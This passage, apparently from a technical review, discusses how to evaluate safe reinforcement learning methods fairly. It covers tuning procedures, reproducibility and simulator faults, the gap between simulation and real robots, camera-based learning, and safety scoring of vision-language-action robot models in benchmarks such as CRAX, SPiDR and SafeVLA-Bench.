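With only the second baseline, Tetteh and Fleming could have reported that the new method cut catastrophes by more than half. They report both baselines and conclude that the comparison provides no evidence about safety. The 2.5% figure comes from one catastrophe in 40 episodes, and the two baselines used different training seeds, so the number of iterations may not explain the whole gap.

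A new method can also avoid a setting that makes its competitors hard to tune. Zhang and colleagues' USL method replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty and then corrects unsafe actions. On a speed-limit task, USL broke the limit on 0.6% of test steps, compared with 27% for a Lagrangian method. But their sensitivity study shows that the Lagrangian method's results depend heavily on the multiplier's learning rate, so the gap might be smaller at another rate. USL is still easier to tune, because its results vary little once the penalty is large enough.

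### Choosing settings by return alone

Most tuning procedures select the setting with the highest return, which in safe reinforcement learning tends to favor agents that ignore the constraint. PPO-Sauté, which shows the agent its remaining safety budget, has a setting called the budget discount. The table gives return and cost at three values of this discount, from the sweep by Tomilin and colleagues.

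| Budget discount | Point Goal: return | Point Goal: cost | Point Push: return | Point Push: cost | Reacher Reach: return | Reacher Reach: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 | 99.8 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 194.4 | 102.2 |
| 0.99 | 34.6 | 93.6 | 16.6 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −5.1 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 11.4 |

Choosing the setting with the highest return selects 0.95 on every task, with costs three to four times the budget. Choosing the highest return among settings within the budget selects 0.999 every time, which satisfies the constraint but yields no return on two of the tasks. A paper could therefore present PPO-Sauté as high-return but unsafe or as safe but ineffective, depending on a selection rule it might not mention.

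Requiring a measured cost of at most 25 creates a smaller problem. Many settings in the CRAX sweep had costs between 24.5 and 25.5, so which of them are eligible depends on chance unless the selection rule leaves a margin.

### Violations during tuning

If an agent has to learn on real equipment, every tuning trial adds to the damage. A 10-million-step Safety Gym run that averages exactly the budget includes 250,000 unsafe steps. At that rate, testing 20 settings with three seeds each would cause 15 million unsafe steps before the final experiment began. The real total would probably be higher, because bad settings often exceed the budget.

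The cost rate and cumulative violation of the final runs exclude violations during tuning. Suppose method A takes 400,000 unsafe steps in a run and works at its default settings, while method B takes 250,000 per run but needs ten trials to find good settings. A looks worse if a paper reports only the final run, but B takes 2.5 million unsafe steps in total, more than six times as many as A. Studies of learning on real machines should report the total safety cost of all trials, including failed and abandoned ones.

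Researchers can tune in simulation first and train on the real machine only once. That avoids most of the harm if the best settings are the same in both places. The large differences between CRAX tasks suggest that this condition needs checking.

### A fair tuning procedure

A fair comparison gives each method the same opportunity to find good settings and chooses among them in the same way. One workable procedure is:

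1. Before any training, fix the tasks, cost budget, training length and number of trials. Write down the settings each method may vary and their ranges, including ordinary ones such as the learning rate and clip range.
2. Give every method the same number of trials, for example 20 randomly chosen combinations. Count informal trials made while developing the new method.
3. For each method, select the setting with the highest return among those whose cost is reliably within the budget. If there are none, select the one with the lowest cost and report that the method failed to meet the constraint.
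4. Retrain the selected setting with new seeds, and test the resulting policies on new episodes.
5. Publish the results of every trial, as well as the result at the default settings.

This procedure gives no extra trials to methods with more settings, because anyone who uses such a method will have to tune those settings too. Some researchers may still consider this unfair to complex methods. Publishing the best result after 1, 5, 10 and 20 trials would show roughly how many trials each method needs to work.

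Algorithms given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of computing time. On the robotic-arm task, Tomilin and colleagues needed 13 minutes for a PPO run and 41 minutes for a SAC run with the same amount of training. With equal computing time, PPO would get about three trials for each SAC trial. Equal trials are the better choice when robot time or safety limits the search, and equal computing time is better when hardware cost does.

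Results also depend on whether a method may use different settings on each task. Tuning it separately for each task shows what it can achieve, but not how well it works without that adjustment, which requires testing one setting on all tasks. In the CRAX sweep, a clip range of 0.1 improved PPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks, so one shared setting could have provided much of the gain from tuning.

Simulator speed determines who can run large tuning sweeps. The sweep of ordinary settings took about 380 runs of 300 million steps each. At the speed PPO reached on the robotic-arm task, the whole sweep would take about two days on one graphics processor. A much smaller sweep by Tetteh and Fleming, with 12 runs of one million steps each, took 242 hours.

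### What shared libraries standardise

Shared libraries run many algorithms with common code for collecting experience, updating networks and recording results. In SafeRL-Kit, which Zhang and colleagues released with their study, all five safe methods build on the same base algorithm and use the same discount factor, batch size, cost limit and policy learning rate. This removes many accidental differences, so a gap between two methods' results is more likely to come from how they handle the constraint.

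The common code can also change the methods. Recovery RL, for instance, switches to a backup policy when danger is high. Its original formulation ends an episode at the first violation, but SafeRL-Kit lets the episode continue. SafeRL-Kit also trains Safety Layer's safety model alongside the policy instead of on data collected beforehand. Both changes have sensible reasons, but a poor result for these versions may not apply to the originals. Likewise, a poor result for CPO without its failure predictor may not apply to the 2017 method.

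Algorithms with the same name can differ between libraries. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX with the OmniSafe version that Tetteh and Fleming used.

| | CRAX | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Four layers of 32 units | Two layers of 64 units |
| Clip range | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Training steps | 500 million | 1 million |
| Change in λ | Proportional to the excess cost | Rescaled by the Adam optimiser |

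The last row has a large effect. Adam is a standard training algorithm that divides each step by the typical size of recent steps. In two driving runs with Adam, the cost exceeded the budget by 45 and by 150 in the first round of training, but λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. With the same learning rate, 0.035, the basic rule would have raised λ by 1.6 and 5.3, respectively.

Tetteh and Fleming found that λ never changed by more than 0.046 per round at this learning rate, so over 50 rounds it could reach at most about 2.3, however dangerous the agent was. A short run with Adam can end above the budget because λ has too little time to rise. A researcher who copied a learning rate from one library to the other would get very different behaviour.

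### Reruns that disagree

Running the same code with the same configuration doesn't always give the same result. Tetteh and Fleming repeated five runs on the middle level of the racing track. Returns differed by up to 47% between a run and its repeat, and in four of the five pairs the cost differed more than twofold at some point in training.

They don't identify the cause, but their computing cluster had several models of graphics processor, which can round numbers differently. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference in one action can lead the robot somewhere else, which changes the data it learns from and makes later differences larger.

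Another of their experiments shows how much this can affect a conclusion. They added a term to the update of the multiplier λ based on how dangerous a camera image looked. Three runs with the term had an average final cost of 41.4, and three without it had 27.5. The difference was almost certainly chance, because the two groups had trained with practically the same algorithm. When they recalculated the updates from their logs with the term removed, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. Without that calculation, a reader could easily have blamed the term for the higher cost.

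### Starting states that ignore the seed

Testing two methods from the same starting states makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult layout affects both. If each method's episodic cost has variance V and the correlation between their costs in matching episodes is r, then

variance of the difference per episode = 2V(1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the paired test needs half as many episodes as an unpaired one for the same precision. Pairing works only if the simulator can recreate a given starting state.

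Tetteh and Fleming found that supplying the same seed twice gave different starting states in the version of Bullet-Safety-Gym they used. They could not pair episodes across policies, so they tested each policy on 200 random episodes instead of the 50 they used elsewhere. For a catastrophe rate of 13%, the larger sample halves the standard error for one policy from 4.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

MetaDrive had less obvious faults. The seed fixed the road layout but not the traffic, so two methods could be tested on the same road with different traffic. The simulator also kept some internal state between episodes, so an episode's result depended on the ones before it. The test scenarios came from the training pool because the scenario numbers wrapped around, so a request for scenario 10,000 from a pool of 10,000 returned scenario 0.

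Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every episode. When they repeated five episodes this way, the returns, costs and lengths were identical. Under this final procedure, their method no longer appeared to reduce catastrophes on the medium driving setting, where an earlier evaluation had shown a drop from 41% to 26%. They had also changed the trained policies and the number of episodes, so the simulator faults may account for only part of the difference.

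Researchers could catch many of these problems before comparing methods by running one saved policy twice from each of several seeds, with the seeds in a different order the second time. If actions are deterministic and the simulator works properly, each seed should produce the same episode both times.

### Do two simulators agree?

Several CRAX tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, but most of them are harder than the originals, so scores from the two suites aren't comparable. Ant Velocity, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, is an exception. Tomilin and colleagues matched the speed limit, episode length and cost budget, and trained PPO-Lagrangian in both suites for two million steps with ten seeds.

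The CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium versions both ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25. CRAX reached its final return after about one million steps, compared with about 1.9 million for Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost budget by less during training. The first policies had returns of about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium, because Safety-Gymnasium allowed policies to output extremely large motor forces and penalized those forces before the simulator limited them.

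This is good evidence that the final results of one method on one task carry over between the two suites. It also suggests that violations during training don't, so cumulative violations from the two suites shouldn't go in the same table. The two setups used different PPO programs and different physics software, and the comparison doesn't show which caused the differences. Running the same PPO program in both simulators would help separate the two causes.

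The check also doesn't show that the suites rank methods in the same order. Testing that would require at least two methods on the same matched task, preferably with a clear gap between them in one suite. Ant Velocity is one of the easier tasks to match, because it has no obstacles and needs only a standard robot and a speed limit.

### What others need to repeat a result

Because identical runs can diverge, Tetteh and Fleming recommend trying to reproduce averages over seeds and their intervals, not individual training curves. But others can reproduce an evaluation exactly if authors release the trained policies, the test seeds and the simulator version. Five of Tetteh and Fleming's racing runs stopped early without saving a trained policy, so nobody can test what those agents had learned.

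To repeat the training, others need the exact code, the version of every library, the type of hardware and a complete list of settings. The list has to include unchanged defaults, since the default clip range may be 0.2 in one library and 0.3 in another. It should also include the units of each learning rate and the optimiser used to update the multiplier. Authors should also publish the range tried for each setting during tuning, the rule for choosing the final values and the result of every trial.

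Results for each run matter more than averages, partly because they show which runs were excluded. One of the racing runs that stopped early had saved only its untrained starting policy. Its method's average training cost was 40.7 with that run and 37.6 without it. Readers can judge the decision to include or exclude such a run only if the paper reports it and explains what happened.

Training logs are useful even when nobody can repeat the run that produced them. Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the multiplier at every update from the recorded costs and matched the logged values to within 0.0000007. Anyone with the same logs could check, without training a new agent, that the multiplier worked as the paper describes.

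## How much do simulated tests say about real safety?

Most researchers test safe reinforcement learning only in simulation. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of control engineering and reinforcement learning, found that safe reinforcement learning studies relied mostly on physics simulators and simple grid worlds. Studies on certifying learned controllers used real robots most often, but most of their experiments were also simulated.

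### What Safety Gym simulates

Ray and colleagues describe the Safety Gym tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, but not as exact simulations of them. For example, driving across a hazard has no physical effect on the robot and changes only the cost. The suite also has solid objects, including movable vases and fixed pillars.

The robot finds these objects with pseudo-lidar, Safety Gym's default substitute for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Pseudo-lidar goes through the simulator's list of objects and records how near each one is and in which direction. A real lidar beam stops at the first surface it hits, but in the simulator a pillar doesn't hide what is behind it. Each kind of object has its own set of readings, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether something is a hazard or a goal.

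The default cost of 1 per unsafe step does not reflect severity. A full-speed collision with a pillar that lasts one step adds a cost of 1, while leaning gently against the pillar for 25 steps uses up the whole budget of 25. Crossing a hazard at twice the speed halves the time spent inside it and therefore the cost, although on real equipment the faster contact would often do more damage.

An episode continues after a violation, so a robot that hits a pillar carries on undamaged, whereas a real collision might break a sensor or end the job. Falls are also less of a problem than they would be for a real walking robot, because Ray and colleagues designed the four-legged Doggo so that even random movements should not tip it over.

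Later suites remove some of these simplifications. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues make the cost of a circular hazard proportional to

max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius),

which is 0 at the edge, 0.5 halfway in and 1 at the centre. In their walking task they square this quantity, so a foot that lands halfway in adds only a quarter of the maximum. A fall adds a further cost and ends the episode. These costs are still design choices. CRAX bases its speed limits on the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches, which gives 1.41 metres per second for the humanoid on Level 1 and 0.71 on Level 3. Neither number comes from a study of how fast a humanoid robot can safely move.

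### What simple tasks can show

Simple tasks let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. In the 2019 results, Lagrangian methods earned some return safely with the Point robot but almost none with Doggo. Ray and colleagues found that unconstrained algorithms could teach Doggo to walk, so the difficulty seems to be learning to walk and avoid hazards together. A failure in a detailed warehouse simulation would have many more possible explanations.

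Simple tasks are also fast to simulate. The CRAX study of random seeds would have taken more than 160 years of continuous movement on real robots.

Conclusions about algorithms and statistics are the most likely to hold outside simulation. A Lagrange multiplier overshoots because of its update rule, which is the same on a real robot. An average over three seeds can be misleading wherever training results vary a lot. Failures in simulation are also more informative than successes. A method that exceeds its safety limit when every hazard is labelled and collisions do no damage is unlikely to do better with a real robot's sensors, unless the real task is easier in some other way.

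Simulated costs don't measure real-world harm. Spending 25 steps in painted circles doesn't correspond to any number of accidents, and a 75% reduction in simulated cost doesn't predict a 75% reduction in injuries. The ranking of methods may also change outside simulation, since one method may depend more than another on accurate sensors or predictable motion.

### Training scenarios and test scenarios

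Safety Gym shuffles its layouts so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. Ray and colleagues did not set aside any layouts for testing. Agents are tested on new layouts, but the same random process generates these and the training layouts. The results therefore don't show how a policy would behave in a room with, for example, twice as many obstacles.

The overlap between training and test scenarios in the MetaDrive study by Tetteh and Fleming may have mattered less than it seems. Each policy trained for a million steps. If episodes averaged 500 steps, a policy would see at most 2,000 of the 10,000 scenarios in the training pool, and most of the 50 test scenarios would be new to it. Confirming this would require a separate test set.

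A better design would train on 9,000 scenarios and report costs separately for those and the other 1,000. If a policy averaged a cost of 20 on the training scenarios and 35 on the others, it would meet a budget of 25 only on roads it had trained on. Testing on longer roads or in denser traffic would show whether it could handle different conditions.

Ray and colleagues proposed two further tests. The first measures how quickly an agent adapts when the safety requirements change but the task stays the same. It could use existing levels, by training the agent on Level 1 and then moving it to Level 2. The second checks whether an agent forgets how to be safe when it gets a new task under the same requirements.

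In a related experiment in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint on Level 3 tasks for half the usual number of steps, then switched to constrained methods for the other half. On the robotic-arm task, every method except FOCOPS ended up over the budget. On the walking task, the procedure improved results, because agents trained with a constraint from the start were too cautious and left much of their budget unused. Whether an agent can learn to be safe after learning the task therefore depends on the task.

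### Changing the physics

Robustness tests run a policy under different physical conditions, such as a changed robot weight or wheel grip, or with errors in what the robot senses and does. Tests that only change the layout keep the robot's weight and grip the same.

The suite *safe-control-gym* (2021) supports such tests on a pole balanced on a moving cart and on simple models of a quadrotor drone. Researchers can disturb the commands sent to the motors, the measurements the controller receives, or physical properties such as mass. They can repeat the same disturbances for every method. The suite also provides the equations of motion, so researchers can compare learned policies with traditional controllers that rely on them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these features may make the suite more suitable than Safety Gym for research on transfer to real robots.

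A thesis based on the suite, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, measures constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer separately. This is useful because a policy can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a drone that flies just below its altitude limit may satisfy the constraint in still air but violate it in a gust.

Some researchers also measure whether earlier training makes learning safer in a new environment. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned to avoid obstacles from camera images in a low-stakes environment and then moved to a more complex, high-stakes one. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study the harder case where the new environment has different physics that are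 unknown in advance.

One method first trains an agent, called the guide, to move around safely without a task. During this training, the guide's actions are disturbed either at random or by a second agent that tries to maximize the safety cost. Another agent, the student, then learns the task in a new environment. In each episode, the student acts until the first unsafe event, and then the guide takes over.

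To measure how much the guide helps, Zubia and colleagues compare the student's first episodes with those of an agent that learns from scratch:

safety jump-start = average of (C_guided − C_scratch) / C_scratch.

Each C is the episode's discounted cost or the budget, whichever is larger. Lower scores are better. Suppose the budget is 25 and an agent learning from scratch has a cost of 100. A student with a cost of 40 scores −0.6. A student with a cost of 10 scores −0.75, the best possible score in this example, because any cost below the budget counts as 25.

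Researchers calculate this score under many versions of the simulated physics and focus on the worst results. With 20 versions, for example, they could average the two worst scores. The single worst score would be less reliable because, when measurements are noisy, the most extreme one tends to be an outlier.

Zubia and colleagues found that guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs without performing worse overall. Some of these guides got the student through training in difficult new environments with no violations, but none of the guides trained without disturbances did. They also proved that a policy stays safe in the new environment if it is safe under large enough changes to the physics in the old one. The proof doesn't establish how strong the training disturbances must be, so the researchers chose their strength by experiment. For some environments, there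 may be no policy that is safe under all the required changes.

A guide that stays still is safe under any physics, but the student learns nothing from it. Zubia and colleagues therefore reward the guide for moving around and measure how quickly the student learns the task.

### From simulator to hardware

The usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot is domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. The hope is that a policy that copes with all of these versions will also cope with the real robot. A constrained policy usually has to keep its average cost across the versions within the limit.

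A policy's average cost across simulated versions of a robot can meet the budget even if the policy exceeds it in some versions. A policy with a cost of 10 in half the versions and 40 in the other half meets a budget of 25 on average. If the real robot behaves like the second half, its cost will be 40. The real robot may also differ from every version, for example because the simulator leaves out play in the steering.

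As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γ / (1 − γ)] × L × D.

Here D is the average difference between the robot's next state in the simulator and in the real world, and L measures how sensitive future cost is to that difference. At γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 99, so with L = 1 and D = 0.1 the bound allows 9.9 extra units of discounted cost, about four times the discounted equivalent of a budget of 25. The actual excess may be much smaller, but small simulator errors can use up a safety margin.

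Measuring D requires data from the real robot, so the SPiDR method uses disagreement between simulators instead. At each step, it runs several versions of the simulator to predict the next state and adds a penalty to the cost proportional to how much their predictions vary. The policy then learns to avoid situations in which small physical differences have large effects.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies satisfied it on both. The Go1 result was the same when they trained with PPO instead of SAC.

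SPiDR's caution did not reduce its reward on the real car. The domain-randomised policy often overshot its target, while SPiDR's slower policy did not, so SPiDR also performed better at the task. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. A third method, RAMU, is also designed to handle simulator errors, but with its default settings it followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Tuning might have improved that result.

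These experiments show that meeting a budget in simulation, even in many varied simulations, can be a poor guide to behaviour on hardware. They are weaker evidence of how often SPiDR's policies would fail. By the earlier rule for clean records, ten trials without a fall only put a policy's fall rate below about 26%, and five trials only put it below 45%. The robots also did no learning on hardware, so the trials measured the finished policy and not violations during real-world learning.

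Training in one simulator and testing in another allows many more trials. On six tasks with five seeds each, As and colleagues found that agents trained in a single version of the simulator or with domain randomisation exceeded the budget on every task, while SPiDR met it on all six. In the race-car task, the test simulator included physical effects that the training simulator left out, and SPiDR was the only method to satisfy the constraint. This matters because simulators that all leave out the same effect could give matching results and still be wrong. The test still covers only one set of omissions, which the researchers knew about and could simulate.

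### Learning from pixels

The agents in most of these benchmarks receive lists of numbers, but many real robots depend on cameras. Ji and colleagues gave Safety-Gymnasium more realistic scenes than Safety Gym, which used basic shapes, and added colour images and optional depth information. *HASARD* sets its tasks in the video game Doom, where the agent sees from the character's viewpoint and has to judge distances, plan ahead and predict what will happen. Earlier 3D suites with camera input offered only simple navigation. The game engine doesn't simulate forces and joints in detail, so HASARD tests how well an agent sees and decides more than how well it controls a body.

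Tomilin and colleagues measured how much the type of input matters. They trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of the CRAX tasks, once with the usual sensor readings, once with images from a camera mounted on the robot, and once with images from a camera outside it. The images were 64 × 64 pixels.

On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images. Even PPO, which has no constraint to satisfy, failed, so the main obstacle on those tasks was learning to act from images. On the other three (goal-reaching, box-pushing and circling), every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from sensor readings, and less still from the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the box.

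The constrained methods were also worse at staying within the budget when they learned from images, especially from the outside camera. They lost reward without becoming reliably safe. Results varied more between seeds as well, so researchers would need more training runs to compare methods with the same precision.

These results concern four methods and small images, and other network designs might do better. In a simpler task, As and colleagues used SPiDR to train a policy to swing up and balance a pole from 64 × 64 greyscale images, and the policy stayed within its cost budget under altered physics. But during training, SPiDR calculated the cost penalty from the pole's exact position in the simulator, which a real camera wouldn't provide. A method's results with sensor readings are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with a camera.

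### Constraints from industry

SafeOR-Gym, by Ramanujam and colleagues, is realistic in a different way. Its nine tasks come from operations research, the study of planning and scheduling. In one, the agent decides which power stations to run and how much electricity each should produce. It violates a constraint if it changes output too quickly, overloads transmission lines, or restarts a generator too soon after shutting it down. In another, the agent blends raw materials in a refinery and violates a constraint if the products miss their specification. Other tasks involve supply chains, chemical production and battery storage on a power grid.

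These constraints resemble real operating limits more closely than painted circles do, and some tasks combine on/off decisions with continuous quantities. The tasks also show how much the choice of what counts as reward or cost depends on the designer. Unmet electricity demand lowers the reward when the agent schedules existing power stations, but adds to the cost when it plans new ones. An agent could therefore stay within its cost limit during a blackout in the first task but not in the second.

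The simulator also corrects many impossible decisions. In the chemical-production tasks, if an agent orders a larger batch than the stock allows, the simulator reduces it to a feasible size and records a cost for the difference. Training can then continue, but a policy that depends on these corrections is safe in a real plant only if the plant has its own system to make them.

### Task success and safe execution

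Newer robot models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a bottle in a rack, and produce the robot's movements. Researchers usually rank these models by how often they complete the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they also complete it safely.

One study added safety measurements to two existing simulated suites, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. The limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for any object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. Each limit applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit doesn't apply when the task is to lay a bottle in a wine rack.

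The severity of a violation is

min(1, amount over the limit / (severe level − limit)).

The severe level for contact force is 400 newtons. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, and the last column of the table gives the average of these scores over all episodes. The table shows four of the 24 models.

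| Model | Suite | Task success | Safe episodes | Successful but unsafe | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 0.255 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |

On the tabletop tasks, VLA-Adapter had the highest share of safe episodes of any model, but it still broke a safety limit in 18% of its episodes. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but about 46% of each model's successful episodes were unsafe.

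The "successful but unsafe" column is a share of all episodes, so a model can score well by failing often. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest figure in the table partly because it failed 31% of its episodes and many of its violations happened in those. Across both suites, 58% of failed episodes included a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones.

Nearly all of these models learned by imitating demonstrations, with nothing in training to discourage excessive force or knocking things over. The results show that a high success rate is poor evidence of safety when safety is not part of the training goal, but they don't show how well constrained training works. Fan and colleagues also trained one model further on pairs of successful attempts, teaching it to prefer the safe attempt in each pair. Its share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training seeds, while its success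 rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used different starting positions from the training, but the same simulator and limits.

Some violations may come from the task or the limits rather than the models. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every model broke a limit. Either the models all make the same avoidable mistake, or the task is nearly impossible within the limits. The models' rankings also changed when Fan and colleagues changed the limits, especially when they halved the force limit.

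Contact force is also one of the quantities the simulator computes least accurately. It calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. In the tabletop tasks, the typical violation of a force limit lasted a single control step, so the simulator is least accurate on the events these limits are meant to catch.

A small trial with a real robot arm suggests that robots can also complete tasks unsafely outside simulation. Fan and colleagues used video to check two kinds of limit and found that 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. With so few attempts, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. They say that their safety score measures compliance with the chosen limits and does not certify physical safety. For example, the simulated scenes contain no people, so the score can't include injuries to them.

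### What a result can support

A benchmark result might support a claim about one policy, a method, or a system someone wants to use. Each claim needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim a simulated test can support is that a particular policy met a particular budget under the tested conditions. Supporting that claim requires a saved policy, enough new test episodes to put the whole confidence interval below the budget, and a description of the conditions, including the simulator version, the scenarios and the physical settings. The domain-randomised policies of As and colleagues met their constraint in simulation. The later failures on hardware don't invalidate that result, but they show that it applied only to the simulator.

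To claim that a method usually meets its budget on a certain kind of task, researchers need many training runs on several representative tasks of that kind, with equal tuning for every method compared. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on 23 of the 24 CRAX tasks, but these provide less evidence than 24 unrelated tasks would, because they are eight types of task at three difficulty levels, all from one team and one simulator. A stronger test would be to develop and tune a method on five of the types and then report its results on the other three. The claim should also name the type of input, because the CRAX methods did worse with cameras.

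Benchmark scores alone can't show that a system is safe to deploy. Suppose a company wants to use a trained policy to drive a cart around a warehouse. It first has to show that the cost function covers the harms that matter there. A cost for hitting shelves doesn't measure the danger to a worker who steps out from behind one. The company then has to base the limits on what causes injury or damage, since the benchmarks' budget of 25 was never meant to reflect either.

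The company also has to test the whole system on the real cart, including the cameras, the brakes and any software that can override the policy. The tests should cover dim light, worn tyres and heavy loads if the cart will meet them in use. If the cart is allowed at most one harmful collision per 1,000 trips, showing by random testing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 trips without one, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. Retraining produces a new policy, so the earlier trips no longer count. Searching for rare failures can reduce the number of trips, but the testers need to know which conditions are likely to cause them.

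A simulator can help identify those conditions if the company first checks it against the real cart, for example by running the same policy through the same situations in both. If the situations with the highest simulated costs are also the worst in reality, the simulator is a reasonable guide to where to concentrate real testing, even if its costs are wrong. If they aren't, a good score in that simulator is weak evidence that the cart is safe. Either way, the company would have to keep recording collisions and near misses once the cart is in use, because the layout, the loads and the people around it will change.
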